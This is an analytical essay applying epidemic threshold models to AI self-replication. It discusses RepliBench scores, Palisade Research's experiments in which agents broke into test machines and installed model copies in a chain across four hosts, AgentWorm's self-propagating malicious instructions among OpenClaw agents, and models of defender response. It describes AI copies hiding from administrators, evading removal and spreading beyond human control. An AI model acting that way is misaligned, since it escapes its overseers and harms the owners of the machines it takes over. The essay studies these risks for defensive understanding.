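# Where the Epidemic Threshold Misleads About AI Replication

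## What the reproduction number says and what it assumes

Self-replication in artificial intelligence (AI) means that a running AI system sets up another running AI system, which can then do the same. Whether a population of such systems could grow without human help depends on how many copies are added and how many are lost. Epidemiologists, who study how diseases spread, have a standard test for this kind of growth, which is that an infection can keep spreading only if each case causes, on average, more than one new case. For AI, the test is whether each copy starts, on average, more than one new copy before it disappears. If so, the population can grow by itself; otherwise, it dies out. But epidemiologists use the test on replicators that do not think, whereas AI copies may plan. The people who hunt AI copies also learn, machines differ in what they can run, computing power is finite,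 and copies of one model may share a weakness that allows them all to be removed at once. The question is how much of the test still holds given these differences.

The reproduction number depends on what counts as a copy. Here, a *copy* is one running AI system that can help to start further running systems. A file of weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) is not a copy while it sits unused on a disk. Crawley and Tanaka (2026) count in much the same way in *Ecology of AI Agents*, a mathematical study of when AI populations grow. Moving weights, acquiring a server or restarting a system adds nothing to their population unless it yields an additional active system that can help to add more. A controller and its internal subagents count once if they act as one system. The new member need not be an exact duplicate; it can be an existing system that joins. A *host* is the machine,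 account or service on which a copy runs. If a copy sends its weights to a hundred machines and only two have enough memory to run the model, it has started at most two copies, and counting files would overstate its success at least fifty times.

The *reproduction number*, R, is the average number of new copies that one copy starts before it is removed. The *removal rate* is the share of copies lost per unit of time, whether through detection, shutdown, expired credentials or an empty account. The *threshold* is the value of R, normally one, that separates certain extinction from possible sustained growth. A population is subcritical when R is below one and supercritical when R is above one. Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019) argue in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)* that a disease's reproduction number is not a biological constant of the pathogen, because it also depends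 on behaviour and environment. R for AI copies likewise depends on the environment as well as the weights, so the same weights could be supercritical on neglected machines and subcritical on a monitored network.

### Two rates and a threshold

The simplest model that contains the threshold is the birth-death process. Each copy starts new copies at a rate b and disappears at a rate d, and neither rate depends on the copy's age, on the number of other copies or on anything that happened earlier. A copy then lasts for a time 1/d on average and starts b copies per unit of time while it lasts, so

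R = b/d.

The population gains copies at rate b and loses them at rate d per existing copy, so its expected size grows exponentially at rate b − d. After time t, n founding copies become n·e^((b − d)t) on average. This growth rate is positive exactly when R exceeds one.

Two populations with the same R can grow at very different speeds if copies last an hour in one and a month in the other, because R is a pure number with no unit of time. The doubling time of a growing population is ln 2/(b − d), which depends on both rates. It is more useful than R to a defender who needs a week to respond to an alarm. *Estimation of reproduction numbers in real time* makes a related complaint that R dominated the media during the COVID-19 pandemic and overshadowed the growth rate, possibly because a number with a meaningful threshold at one is easier to grasp than a rate.

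In the version of Crawley and Tanaka's model without cooperation, every copy makes one attempt to add others during each interval. An attempt succeeds with probability q, a success adds κ new copies on average, and a fraction μ of the existing copies disappears. The population grows if κq exceeds μ, so R = κq/μ and the critical success probability is μ/κ. If each success adds one new copy, the success rate must exceed 5% for growth when one copy in twenty disappears during an interval, and 50% when half of them do. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate per attempt measured in a test network, but such a rate cannot show whether a model is above or below the threshold unless κ and μ are also known.

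A growing expected size does not guarantee that any particular population survives, because the first few copies may all disappear by bad luck. Let x be the chance that the line descending from one copy dies out. The next event in that line is either the copy's removal, with probability d/(b + d), or the start of a new copy, with probability b/(b + d), after which two lines have to die out instead of one. Hence

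x = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)]·x².

This equation has two solutions, x = 1 and x = d/b = 1/R. Below the threshold 1/R is greater than one and cannot be a probability, so extinction is certain. Above it the smaller solution applies. If n copies found the population and their lines fare independently, all of them die out with probability (1/R)^n, and the population survives with probability

1 − (1/R)^n.

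Epidemiologists use the same formula. Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe (2020) note in *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?* that it was used during the 2014–2016 West African Ebola epidemic to estimate the chance of sustained transmission in Nigeria if the virus arrived there.

Below the threshold, the useful figure is the total number of copies that ever run. One founding copy starts R others on average, those start R², and the next generation has R³. Including the founder, the average total is 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R). The table gives these figures for copies that last ten days on average.

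| R | Expected population | One founding copy: chance of survival | Ten founding copies: chance of survival | Average total from one copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | halves every 69 days | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.99 | halves every 693 days | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1.01 | doubles every 693 days | 1% | 9% | no finite average |
| 1.1 | doubles every 69 days | 9% | 61% | no finite average |
| 2 | doubles every 7 days | 50% | 99.9% | no finite average |

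The threshold is exactly one, but very little changes as R crosses it. At R = 0.99 the expected population halves in almost two years, and at R = 1.01 it doubles in almost two years, a difference nobody could see in a month of observation. Over the same range, a lone copy's chance of founding a lasting population rises from zero to one in a hundred. The average total grows without limit as R approaches one from below, but it does so without any jump. Individual copies hardly differ on the two sides of the threshold. About 53% disappear without starting another copy at R = 0.9, and 48% do at R = 1.1.

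A population with R below 1 can therefore look alarming, and one with R above 1 can look harmless. Arinaminpathy and McLean (2009), in *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections*, compare a pathogen at R = 0.1 with one at R = 0.9. Neither can establish itself, but the second causes far larger outbreaks. They treat a pathogen as having emerged once its probability of dying out by chance falls below one in a million. Under the formula above, AI copies meet this criterion when 20 are running at R = 2, or 145 at R = 1.1.

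These percentages are less trustworthy than the location of the threshold. The birth-death process is a branching process, in which each member leaves a random number of offspring. *Reproduction numbers for epidemic models with households and other social structures* states that, except in the trivial case where every member has exactly one child, a branching process has some chance of surviving forever if and only if R is above one. It also states that any strictly increasing function of R that equals one when R equals one marks the same threshold. The threshold therefore gives no basis for calling R = 2 "twice as dangerous" as R = 1.

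The survival chance depends on how unevenly copies reproduce. In the birth-death process, some copies disappear at once while others last for many times the average. If every copy ran for the same length of time and started others at random moments, a lone copy would survive 18% of the time at R = 1.1, twice the figure in the table, and 80% of the time at R = 2. *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions* reports that variation between individuals also changes the probability of a disease epidemic at a given reproduction number. An observer also can't determine R from a growth curve alone. As *The Failure of R0* recounts, Breban and colleagues found that a single set of population-level equations was compatible with a broad range of reproduction numbers, depending on the rules that individuals follow. The derivation above avoids this problem only because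 it starts from the individual copy.

### Three senses of "sharp"

Two people can agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether the threshold is sharp, because "sharp" can describe its location, steepness or reversibility. In general, a threshold is sharp if a small change in conditions produces a large change in outcome, but it may be sharp in one of these respects and not in another.

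A threshold has a definite location if an exact value of the conditions separates certain extinction from possible growth. The birth-death process has such a threshold at R = 1, though in practice it may be hard to tell which side of it a population is on.

Steepness is how quickly the outcome changes as conditions pass the threshold. With one founding copy, each hundredth added to R just above one raises the chance of survival by about one percentage point. With a thousand founding copies, the same formula gives a 99.995% chance at R = 1.01 and zero at R = 0.99. The outcome therefore changes gradually with R after a single copy escapes but almost all at once after a mass escape, even though the threshold and each copy's abilities are the same. This effect of the number of founders differs from a critical population size, below which a population shrinks and above which it grows under the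 same conditions. Crawley and Tanaka obtain a critical size only by letting copies cooperate.

The chance of a large outbreak rises smoothly from zero as R increases, even though single outbreaks at the same R can end very differently. Thompson and colleagues show the distribution of outcomes when one infected person enters a population of 1,000 at R = 2. Virtually every outbreak ends with either 1 to 20 or 700 to 860 people ever infected. Conditions are identical in every run, so chance determines which group an outbreak falls into. They also warn against equating survival with severity. An outbreak may get past the early phase, when it could die out by chance, without ever exceeding the capacity for treatment. Whether it counts as severe can depend on whether one looks at the number infected at once, the total infected or the duration. For AI copies, too, the survival formula gives the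 chance that a population persists beyond its first accidents, but does not measure how much damage follows.

Reversibility means that if conditions return to what they were, the outcome does too. The birth-death process has this property in the sense that any population, however large, starts to shrink as soon as d exceeds b again. The decline can be slow, so a defender who has brought R just under one has put the population on course to die out but may still have years of work left. A population of a million copies that last ten days on average, pushed down to R = 0.9, takes almost four years to shrink to an expected size of one, and it produces on average another nine million copies along the way.

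### Which abilities enter which rate

The rates b and d are abstract without an account of what a model would have to do to change them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, provided one in 2025. *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divides autonomous replication into four domains: obtaining the model's weights, replicating onto computing hardware, obtaining resources such as money and computing power, and persisting on that hardware for long periods. It derives these domains using a modified form of fault tree analysis, an engineering method that starts from an unwanted event and works backwards through everything that has to happen for it to occur. The tree's branches end in 20 task families, which contain 86 tasks in total.

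Replicating onto hardware is the ability most clearly tied to b. AISI's *RepliBench* announcement describes one task family for this ability, in which an agent must deploy copies of itself across a network of machines. The evaluation then checks whether such a copy can do the task again. This check matters because a system that cannot start others does not count as a copy here and adds nothing to b.

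A copy that keeps its access to a machine and avoids coming back under human control lasts longer. This lowers the removal rate d and so raises R, even if the copy gets no faster at starting others. Halving d raises R as much as doubling the birth rate b, but it raises the growth rate less. With b = 1.2 and d = 1 per week, doubling b raises the growth rate from 0.2 to 1.4 per week, while halving d raises it only to 0.7.

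Resources affect both rates. Money pays for the next copy's computing time, which raises b, and it keeps existing copies running that would otherwise disappear for lack of funds. For closed models, the ability to obtain weights mainly affects whether there is a founding copy at all, and so n rather than R. Extracting the weights from a guarded server is hard, but it may have to happen only once, because a copy running outside already has them, though each later copy still has to get the file to its new host. Anyone can download the weights of an openly released model.

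The 2025 scores are out of date, but they show which abilities developed faster. The best model in the original paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest variants. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that, on a subset of 11 families, the leading model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. The strongest models did well at obtaining computing power and money but poorly at replicating onto hardware and staying there. They had gained the ability to gather the inputs to b faster than the abilities that turn those inputs into a lasting population. By October 2026, some models had completed the whole chain in simplified tests, according to Zhou and Freeman (2026) in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating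 without access to a datacenter*.

R cannot be calculated from RepliBench scores. AISI tested the parts of replication separately and claimed only that a model unable to do all the tasks probably could not replicate. Passing every test would not prove that a model could replicate. The scores also measure the chance of success within ten tries, which is not a rate. A model that needs ten attempts may lose its host after the third, and a model that needs a month per attempt may have an excellent score but a negligible b. Above all, d depends on the defenders as much as on the model, so testing the model alone cannot determine it.

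### Five assumptions behind a constant R

All the results derived from b and d assume that both rates are the same for every copy at all times, and that each copy's fate is independent of the others'. These conditions can be separated into five assumptions, and there is reason to doubt each of them for AI copies.

| Assumption | Its place in the birth-death process | The disanalogy that breaks it |
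|---|---|---|
| Fixed behaviour | b and d reflect one unchanging way of acting | Copies can plan, wait and change their method after a failure |
| Passive defenders | d stays the same however many copies run and however long they have run | Defenders investigate, learn and close the openings that earlier copies used |
| Identical hosts | One b and one d hold for every copy | Machines, accounts and services differ in entry cost, computing power and removal rate |
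| Unlimited hosts | b does not fall as copies fill up the available hosts | Few hosts can run a capable model, and their owners want them for other work |
| Independent removals | The extinction chances of n lines multiply to (1/R)^n | Copies may share a model, provider or weakness, so that one event removes many |

Modellers make these assumptions knowingly. Arinaminpathy and McLean treat all hosts as equally susceptible and ignore the depletion of hosts, which they consider reasonable while cases are few. They concede that large outbreaks would deplete the supply of susceptible people and prompt social distancing and public health measures. They do drop the assumption that the pathogen's behaviour is fixed. Their pathogen begins with a reproduction number of zero in humans and can acquire a series of adaptations that raise it to two, so starting below the threshold does not guarantee extinction.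 An AI copy might also change its behaviour, and it could do so in response to what has failed rather than through chance mutation.

Crawley and Tanaka also state their model's assumptions. They hold the mix of different systems fixed as the population grows, keep the fraction lost per interval constant, and keep the number of copies gained per success constant because computing power, credentials and recruitable systems do not run short within the range they consider. They suggest letting losses rise with population size if larger populations are easier to detect, and letting gains vary with it if resources become scarce. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) apply a reproduction number to the spread of unsafe behaviour between AI agents that are already running, and they meet the same obstacles. They write that finite capacity, repeated contacts,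 shared causes of failure and policy gates can all shift their threshold, and they conclude that the reproduction number should be estimated for each deployment.

The five assumptions can make the estimate of R too high or too low. A copy that learns from failure may raise b or lower d, while defenders who learn raise d. Scarcity of hosts lowers R as the population grows. If copies occupy half of the suitable hosts and new attempts land at random, an R that began at 2 falls to 1. Differences between hosts can raise or lower R, depending on where the copies start.

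Dependence between removals can make the survival formula wrong even when it doesn't change R. The formula gives ten copies at R = 2 a 99.9% chance of survival. If there is also a 20% chance that their common provider shuts them all down in a single action on the first day, their chance of survival drops to just under 80%. Starting with a thousand copies at the same provider would not raise it above 80%, because the copies' chances of dying out are no longer independent and can't be multiplied.

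## The view that the threshold holds for AI as for any replicator

Someone could accept that all five assumptions fail for AI copies and still argue that the threshold holds. The birth-death process needs constant rates to give a doubling time or a chance of survival, but additions can be compared with losses even when the rates change. Few authors have directly defended this position for AI, so any statement of its strongest case is partly a reconstruction.

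### The accounting argument

Over any period, the number of copies at the end equals the number at the start, plus the copies added, minus the copies lost. This holds for bacteria, computer worms and AI systems that plan, since it follows from counting. Dividing the additions and losses by the number of copies running gives the rates b and d for that period, and the population grew if b was larger than d. Intelligence can affect population size only through these two rates. A copy that stays inactive while administrators are watching reduces d, and a copy that works out a new way into a machine increases b.

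The claim that a population grows when additions (b) exceed losses (d) is true by definition, so it can't tell anyone which populations will grow. A useful threshold requires a further premise, that b − d passes through zero from negative to positive as some condition gradually changes. This is plausible for the success rate of replication attempts. A model that never succeeds adds no copies, so its population shrinks if there are any losses. If a model that always succeeds would spread, some success rate in between balances additions and losses. But such a balance point need not exist. If no reachable host can run the model, its population won't grow even if it can break into every host. If nobody ever removes a copy, any success rate above zero produces growth.

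Suppose that copies last ten days on average, make one attempt a day and gain one copy per success. R is then ten times the success rate, so it reaches one when the rate reaches 10%. A model that improves from 9% to 11% has gained no new kind of ability, but its copies have gone from certain extinction to possible growth. A developer who expects the crossing to come with a dramatic new skill may therefore miss it.

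The main objection is that an R that changes with circumstances describes past growth but predicts little. Copies may have an R of 1.3 in March, then 0.4 in April because defenders closed an opening, or 3 because the copies found another one. If R has to be measured again after every such change, the claim that a population grows when R is above one seems to be a tautology.

A supporter of the threshold can reply that R is useful even without a forecast. If 120 copies started last week and 100 disappeared, the population is growing and the present measures are too weak. One sixth fewer additions, or one fifth more removals, would have stopped the growth. This reply seems right to the extent that defenders can count the copies. If they consistently detect half of both additions and losses, the ratio is still correct. But if copies get better at hiding, defenders miss more of the new ones while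 still counting the old ones they remove, so the measured R may fall as the true R rises. Epidemiologists also face unreported cases, but AI copies might conceal themselves on purpose.

### Palisade's replication experiment

The experiments show how quickly a success rate can rise. In 2025, UK AISI found that the models it tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, although they succeeded at many of the components. In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested the components in sequence. They believe they are the first to show a model breaking into a machine and copying itself there from start to finish.

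Each run involved two simulated machines on an isolated network. The agent ran on one, and the other ran a web application in which the researchers had planted a single flaw. They built four such applications, each with a different common type of flaw. All four were easy to exploit and had no further defences. The agent received the target's address and an instruction to break in and install a working AI system. It had to find the flaw, gain control of the machine, transfer the weights and start the model. A run succeeded if the new system answered requests.

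The open-weight models, all from the Qwen family, copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers and can't access their own weights, so the researchers gave them the weights of Qwen3.5-122B to install. The table gives the results against the first of the four applications, except in the two rows for later hops, where a replica from the previous stage attacked the other applications.

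| Agent | Weights installed | Successes in runs without a refusal | Success rate | Rate if refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
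| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, first hop | its own | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, second hop | its own | 10 of 114 | 9% | 9% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, third hop | its own | 6 of 94 | 6% | 1% |

The Claude models improved almost entirely in the steps after the break-in. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs but copied the weights across in only eight and got a model responding in two. Claude Opus 4.6 gained control about as often and usually finished the installation. Most of Qwen3.5-122B's runs also failed after the break-in, which Air and colleagues attribute mainly to transfers that timed out and agents that ran out of working memory. Ordinary progress in software work removes such obstacles, but the pace was uneven. In the example above, where R is ten times the success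 rate, the Claude figures would correspond to an R of 0.6, 1.6 and 8.1, so a model could cross the threshold from one release to the next without its R ever being close to one.

In 81% of its attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 left a copy of Qwen3.5-122B running on the new machine, not a copy of itself. Qwen then succeeds at its own rate of 6% to 19%. A hundred attempts by Claude would leave about 81 Qwen copies, and if each of these made one attempt, they would add between 5 and 15 more. Claude's skill therefore raises the number of initial copies but not R, which is determined by Qwen's skill. Air and colleagues present the Claude and GPT results as an estimate of what open-weight models will achieve as they catch up, and the 81% is best read that way.

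Refusals also lower R, because a copy that declines to attack counts the same as one that tries and fails. The last column is therefore the relevant one for an unmodified model. The higher rates apply if somebody has trained the refusals away, which is possible with any open-weight model.

Air and colleagues also tested whether replication could continue without their help between stages. They rented four virtual machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and planted a different weakness on each of the last three. They then gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the Canadian machine. It broke into the American machine, copied itself there and passed on the prompt, and the new copy did the same to the Finnish machine. The chain reached India after 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it there with the last copy working. The test shows that copies of copies can work, as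 they must for R to stay above zero over several generations. It doesn't measure how large R is, because the researchers gave each copy only one target, so no copy could start more than one other.

### From a chain to 13,000 copies

Palisade also published a simulator that extrapolates from these results. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the simulator uses the measured replication times and success rates, and assumes that every new copy attacks further machines and that targets are unlimited. With Claude Opus, it projects 13,000 replicas within twelve hours.

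Simple compounding reproduces this figure. Suppose that every copy makes one attempt every 45 minutes, which lies within the 30 to 60 minutes that Air and colleagues report per replication. If 81% of attempts succeed and no copy disappears, the population multiplies by 1.81 in each round. Twelve hours contain sixteen rounds, and

1.81^16 ≈ 13,000.

The population doubles about every 53 minutes. By contrast, Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days for small models that spread over household devices.

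The calculation can't show whether AI copies are above the threshold, because it assumes no removals, so any success rate above zero gives growth. It also gives every replica Claude's success rate, even though the model Claude installed was Qwen. At the 19% success rate Qwen3.5-122B achieved on its first hop, the same sixteen rounds yield 16 copies instead of 13,000. At Qwen3.6-27B's 33%, they yield 96.

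The result is an upper limit, as Palisade's researchers say, mainly because it assumes unlimited targets. In the last 45 minutes, more than 7,000 copies would each have to find a new machine that is reachable, has a weakness as easy to exploit as the planted ones and can run the model. Qwen3.5-122B ran on two H100 processors, expensive chips made for data centres, so 13,000 copies would occupy 26,000 of them. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, but they did not test this.

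Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity who was not involved in the study, doubts that even the measured success rates would carry over to real networks. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes his remarks to The Guardian, in which he compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected a far less frightening outcome in a company network with even moderate monitoring. He added that sending 100 gigabytes through such a network for every new host would be conspicuous. Air and colleagues concede that their targets lacked the defences of real systems and that large transfers are detectable in principle. They answer that such transfers are routine where people work with AI models, and that companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion.

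O'Reilly and Palisade differ over the sizes of b and d, but neither needs to dispute that the balance between them decides whether copies spread. If copies lasted ten days on average and made an attempt every 45 minutes, each would make 320 attempts, and R would exceed one even at a low success rate, as long as more than one attempt in 320 succeeded. But the ten-day figure describes intrusions in general, and O'Reilly argues that this kind would be unusually noisy. If the transfer led to a copy's detection within six hours, the copy would have time for eight attempts, and at a success rate of 5%, R would be 0.4. Of the two objections, the one about conspicuous transfers seems more serious, because early detection removes the many further attempts that would make up for a low success rate.

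Experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using AI agents to automate known techniques than about AI spreading on its own initiative. The threshold offers limited reassurance about such criminals because it concerns growth without outside help. If copies last ten days and have an R of 0.9, a criminal who launches ten new ones every day will eventually keep about 1,000 running. The population would die out if the criminal stopped launching copies, but the criminal has no reason to stop.

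### AgentWorm and its two reproduction numbers

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) do include removals in their projection, in *AgentWorm*. They studied OpenClaw, an open-source platform with more than 40,000 active AI agents that run on their owners' machines and exchange messages. In their experiment, an agent receives malicious instructions from another agent, stores them among its own settings and passes them on. Infection does not copy a model, move its weights or add to the number of running agents, but the arithmetic of spread is similar. Zhang and colleagues come close to stating the threshold view when they write that any reproduction number above one guarantees a self-sustaining exponential outbreak.

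They ran 2,250 trials on an isolated testbed, with five models, three delivery routes and three kinds of harmful task. A trial succeeded if the instructions stayed in the victim's settings, took effect after a restart and went out again in a later conversation. Success rates ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5, and the overall rate was 63%. To project an outbreak, they assume that each agent has five contacts per cycle of interaction and multiply these by the success rate:

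5 × 0.40 = 2.0 and 5 × 0.84 = 4.2.

The range depends on retries as well as on the models, because each trial allowed up to three attempts on a victim. Using only the first-attempt success rates, 22% for Kimi-K2.5 and 62% for Minimax-M2.5, the range would be 1.1 to 3.1.

Zhang and colleagues label these products R0, the usual symbol for a reproduction number at the start of an outbreak. But they are new infections per cycle, whereas R counts new infections before removal. In the notation of the birth-death process they correspond to b. The paper therefore also gives a reproduction number that takes account of cleaning, by which an operator resets an infected agent and makes it susceptible again. If operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, an infection lasts about 20 cycles and can cause many more new ones than it does in a single cycle. Zhang and colleagues convert both per-cycle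 figures into continuous rates before dividing them:

R = ln(1 + new infections per cycle) / −ln(1 − share cleaned per cycle).

For 2.0 and 4.2 new infections per cycle, this gives R values of about 21 and 32. The sentence about a guaranteed outbreak is true only of these numbers. By the same formula, instructions that cause 2.0 new infections per cycle would die out if operators cleaned more than two thirds of infected agents each cycle. At 4.2, operators would have to clean more than 81%.

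Agents that already carry the instructions can't catch them again, so the infection settles at an endemic level, where new infections balance cleaning. That level is 95% to 97% of all agents with 5% cleaning, depending on the model, and 37% to 58% with 50% cleaning. If agents have only one contact per cycle and operators clean half of the infected ones, the outbreak dies out at the average success rate. Zhang and colleagues conclude that frequent cleaning alone cannot prevent a large outbreak. Their equations support this for five contacts per cycle and the cleaning rates they tried, but not for the higher rates just mentioned, though those may be unrealistic for 40,000 separate owners.

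They expect real outbreaks to spread more slowly than projected. In real channels, other messages would distract agents from the malicious ones, human readers might notice the malicious messages, and some operators would have changed the default settings. One of these settings, which confines an agent's changes to a temporary environment, cut the success rate to zero in their tests, but none of the 82 readable public configuration files they found had it switched on. Another setting stopped agents from carrying out the harmful task but not from infecting others. A defender who looked only for harmful acts would count these agents as uninfected and underestimate R.

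### What each projection assumes

The simulator and the AgentWorm projection both apply the accounting argument, but they fill in its rates by different assumptions.

| Assumption | Palisade's simulator | AgentWorm projection |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed behaviour | Yes: every copy keeps the same speed and success rate | Yes: the success rate already includes up to three attempts and then stays constant |
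| Passive defenders | Yes: nobody removes a copy | Yes: operators clean the same share per cycle however large the outbreak |
| Identical hosts | Yes: every target is as easy as the test machines | Yes: all agents run the same model and have equally many contacts |
| Unlimited hosts | Yes | No: there are 40,000 agents |
| Independent removals | Does not arise, as there are no removals | Yes: no single event cleans many agents at once |

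The simulator assumes no removals and an endless supply of easy targets, so it can only overstate growth at a given success rate. Copies that improved with practice would partly offset this, but hardly enough to make up for the shortage of easy targets. The AgentWorm projection could be wrong in either direction. A version of the instructions that adapted to refusals could spread faster than projected, but operators who found that 95% of their agents had been compromised would presumably start cleaning more than 5% of them per cycle. They could also press for an update that turned on the protective setting by default. New infections would then stop among all the updated agents at about the same time, and nobody could have predicted this from an R of 32 measured the day before.

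## The view that replication would be a drawn-out contest with defenders who learn

AI copies might provoke the same kind of response as the malicious instructions in the AgentWorm projection. As the population grows, defenders notice it and remove copies faster, so R drops back towards one. When they lose interest, R slowly rises again. If that is right, the years of struggle over R's value matter more than the day it first exceeds one.

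*What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) quotes the security researcher Michael Bailey, who expects AI to "change the economics between attackers and defenders" and to "redistribute" the work. That leaves open who gains. Suppose AI halves the cost of an attack and the cost of a removal, while both sides spend as much as before. The rates b and d both double, so R stays the same, but a growing population now doubles in half the time. Defenders who still need a month to approve a fix are worse off, even though both sides' costs fell equally.

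In *Import AI 467*, an issue of his AI research newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark expects the future internet to resemble a "complex ecology" of attacking and defending AI agents. He thinks people may have to release defending agents that act as a kind of white blood cell. He was commenting on a worm that a team led from the University of Toronto built and tested on a simulated network. The worm runs an openly available model on the machines it takes over, and about 37% of its full attacks succeeded. Neither Bailey nor Clark claims that R would settle near one. That part is a reconstruction, and a small model shows what it requires.

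### A removal rate that rises with the population

Let the removal rate be d(1 + N/D), where N is the number of copies running and D is the population at which the removal rate has doubled. A small D means that defenders react strongly to a few copies. If b stays constant, the population changes by

(b − d)N − dN²/D

copies per unit of time. This is zero when

N = D(R − 1),

where R = b/d is the reproduction number before defenders respond. Below that level the population grows and above it the population shrinks, so it settles there. The table gives the result for D = 1,000 and copies that last ten days if nobody responds.

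| R before the response | Settled population | Average life of a copy at that level | Copies removed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 10 | 9.9 days | 1 |
| 1.1 | 100 | 9.1 days | 11 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 5 days | 200 |
| 4 | 3,000 | 2.5 days | 1,200 |

The threshold is still exactly one, because a handful of copies alarms nobody and so faces the original removal rate d. But crossing it slightly does little harm. Without a response from defenders, a surviving population at R = 1.1 grows until something else stops it, whereas here it levels off at 100 copies. A population that small may die out by chance. If D were 100, the population at R = 1.1 would level off at ten copies and die out after about six months on average. With D = 1,000, the hundred copies would typically last for decades.

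Keeping the population steady can take a lot of work. If R was 2 before the defenders responded, they have to remove 200 copies a day, or 73,000 a year, to hold the number at 1,000. During this stalemate, measured R would be close to one, whatever it had been before the response. If the defenders stopped, R would return to 2 and growth would resume, so a value near one doesn't mean that the copies are nearly beaten.

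The stalemate also requires defenders to remove more and more copies as the population grows. Suppose that at R = 2 they can manage at most 150 removals a day beyond those that would happen anyway. Holding the population at 1,000 takes 100 of these extra removals, which they can manage. Above 1,500 copies, the population would grow by more than 150 a day without extra removals, so the defenders can't keep up. The population therefore has a critical size of 1,500, even though the copies do not cooperate. If the defenders could manage fewer than 100 extra removals a day, the population would never settle. Crossing the threshold can therefore have abrupt consequences if defenders run out of staff, rather than the gradual ones that follow when the response grows with the population.

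### Response lag and doubling time

The analysis so far has assumed that defenders react instantly, but in practice they have to notice the copies, work out how they spread, write a fix and get others to install it. If this takes 30 days and the number of copies doubles every three days, there will be ten doublings, or about 1,000-fold growth, before the response takes effect. More generally, a response lag L and a doubling time T allow growth by a factor of 2^(L/T). A month's lag is therefore tolerable if copies double every two months, but not if they double every day.

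If the removal rate depends on how many copies were running L days ago, the model becomes the delayed logistic equation from ecology, and its behaviour depends only on the ratio of the lag L to the doubling time T. When the lag is shorter than about half a doubling time, the population rises smoothly to a stable level. When it is between about 0.5 and 2.3 doubling times, the population overshoots that level and then swings around it, less each time. With a longer lag, the swings never die away.

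When copies last ten days, a 30-day lag in the defenders' response is harmless at R = 1.1, because the population takes 69 days to double. At R = 2 it doubles in a week, so the lag lasts 4.3 doubling times. With D = 1,000, the population then overshoots its settled level of 1,000 and reaches roughly 7,500 before falling. About a month later it is close to extinction, because defenders are still reacting to the peak. In this model the slow defenders eventually win, but only if they can cut a copy's average life from ten days to little more than one. Defenders limited to 150 extra removals a day would lose control long before the peak.

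Whether AI replication would be a drawn-out contest or a one-sided one therefore depends on two quantities that R does not include: how long defenders take to respond relative to the AI population's doubling time, and how many removals they can sustain.

### Awareness in human epidemics

People who hear of an illness nearby avoid contact, and epidemiologists have studied how this changes outbreaks. *The spread of awareness and its impact on epidemic outbreaks* (Funk, Gilad and colleagues, 2009) models awareness that passes from person to person alongside the disease and fades as it travels. In a population where anyone could meet anyone, awareness made outbreaks smaller but did not change the threshold. The same is true of the feedback model above. When people reacted to cases near them, however, awareness could stop an outbreak that would otherwise have spread. It worked best when people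 heard about the disease from the same contacts who might infect them.

For AI copies, this suggests that it matters who hears of a break-in first. If a company immediately warns the partners whose networks connect to its own, the warning hinders the very next copies, even when only one copy exists. This raises d, and so raises the ability a model needs to reach R = 1. A national alert that goes out at 10,000 copies affects only N/D, so it limits the size of the population but does not prevent it from becoming established.

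Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020) studied the delayed version in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics*. In their model, people protect themselves more as the death rate rises, but deaths lag infections. A fast rise often led to a plateau, a long shoulder or repeated oscillations, instead of the single symmetrical peak of simple epidemic models. These shapes resembled the COVID-19 death curves of many places. However, the model did not predict that people would usually begin to move around more before deaths first peaked. Adding fatigue and long-term changes in behaviour could account for this.

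Fatigue is a problem for the contest view, which assumes that defenders will keep up their effort for as long as the copies keep trying. Security staff may tire, as the public did. In the model, fatigue raises D, and doubling D doubles the settled population.

### Code Red, Mirai and Conficker

People fighting past computer worms learned as they went, while the worms themselves could not plan. Defenders responded within a day to Code Red, which attacked Microsoft web servers. Its virulent version began to spread at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July 2001 and stopped at midnight, as its author had programmed. It infected about 350,000 machines, but more than 150,000 of them had stopped spreading it before midnight because people had patched, rebooted or filtered them. Earlier models without defenders could reproduce the rise in the worm's activity but not its fall after 20:00.

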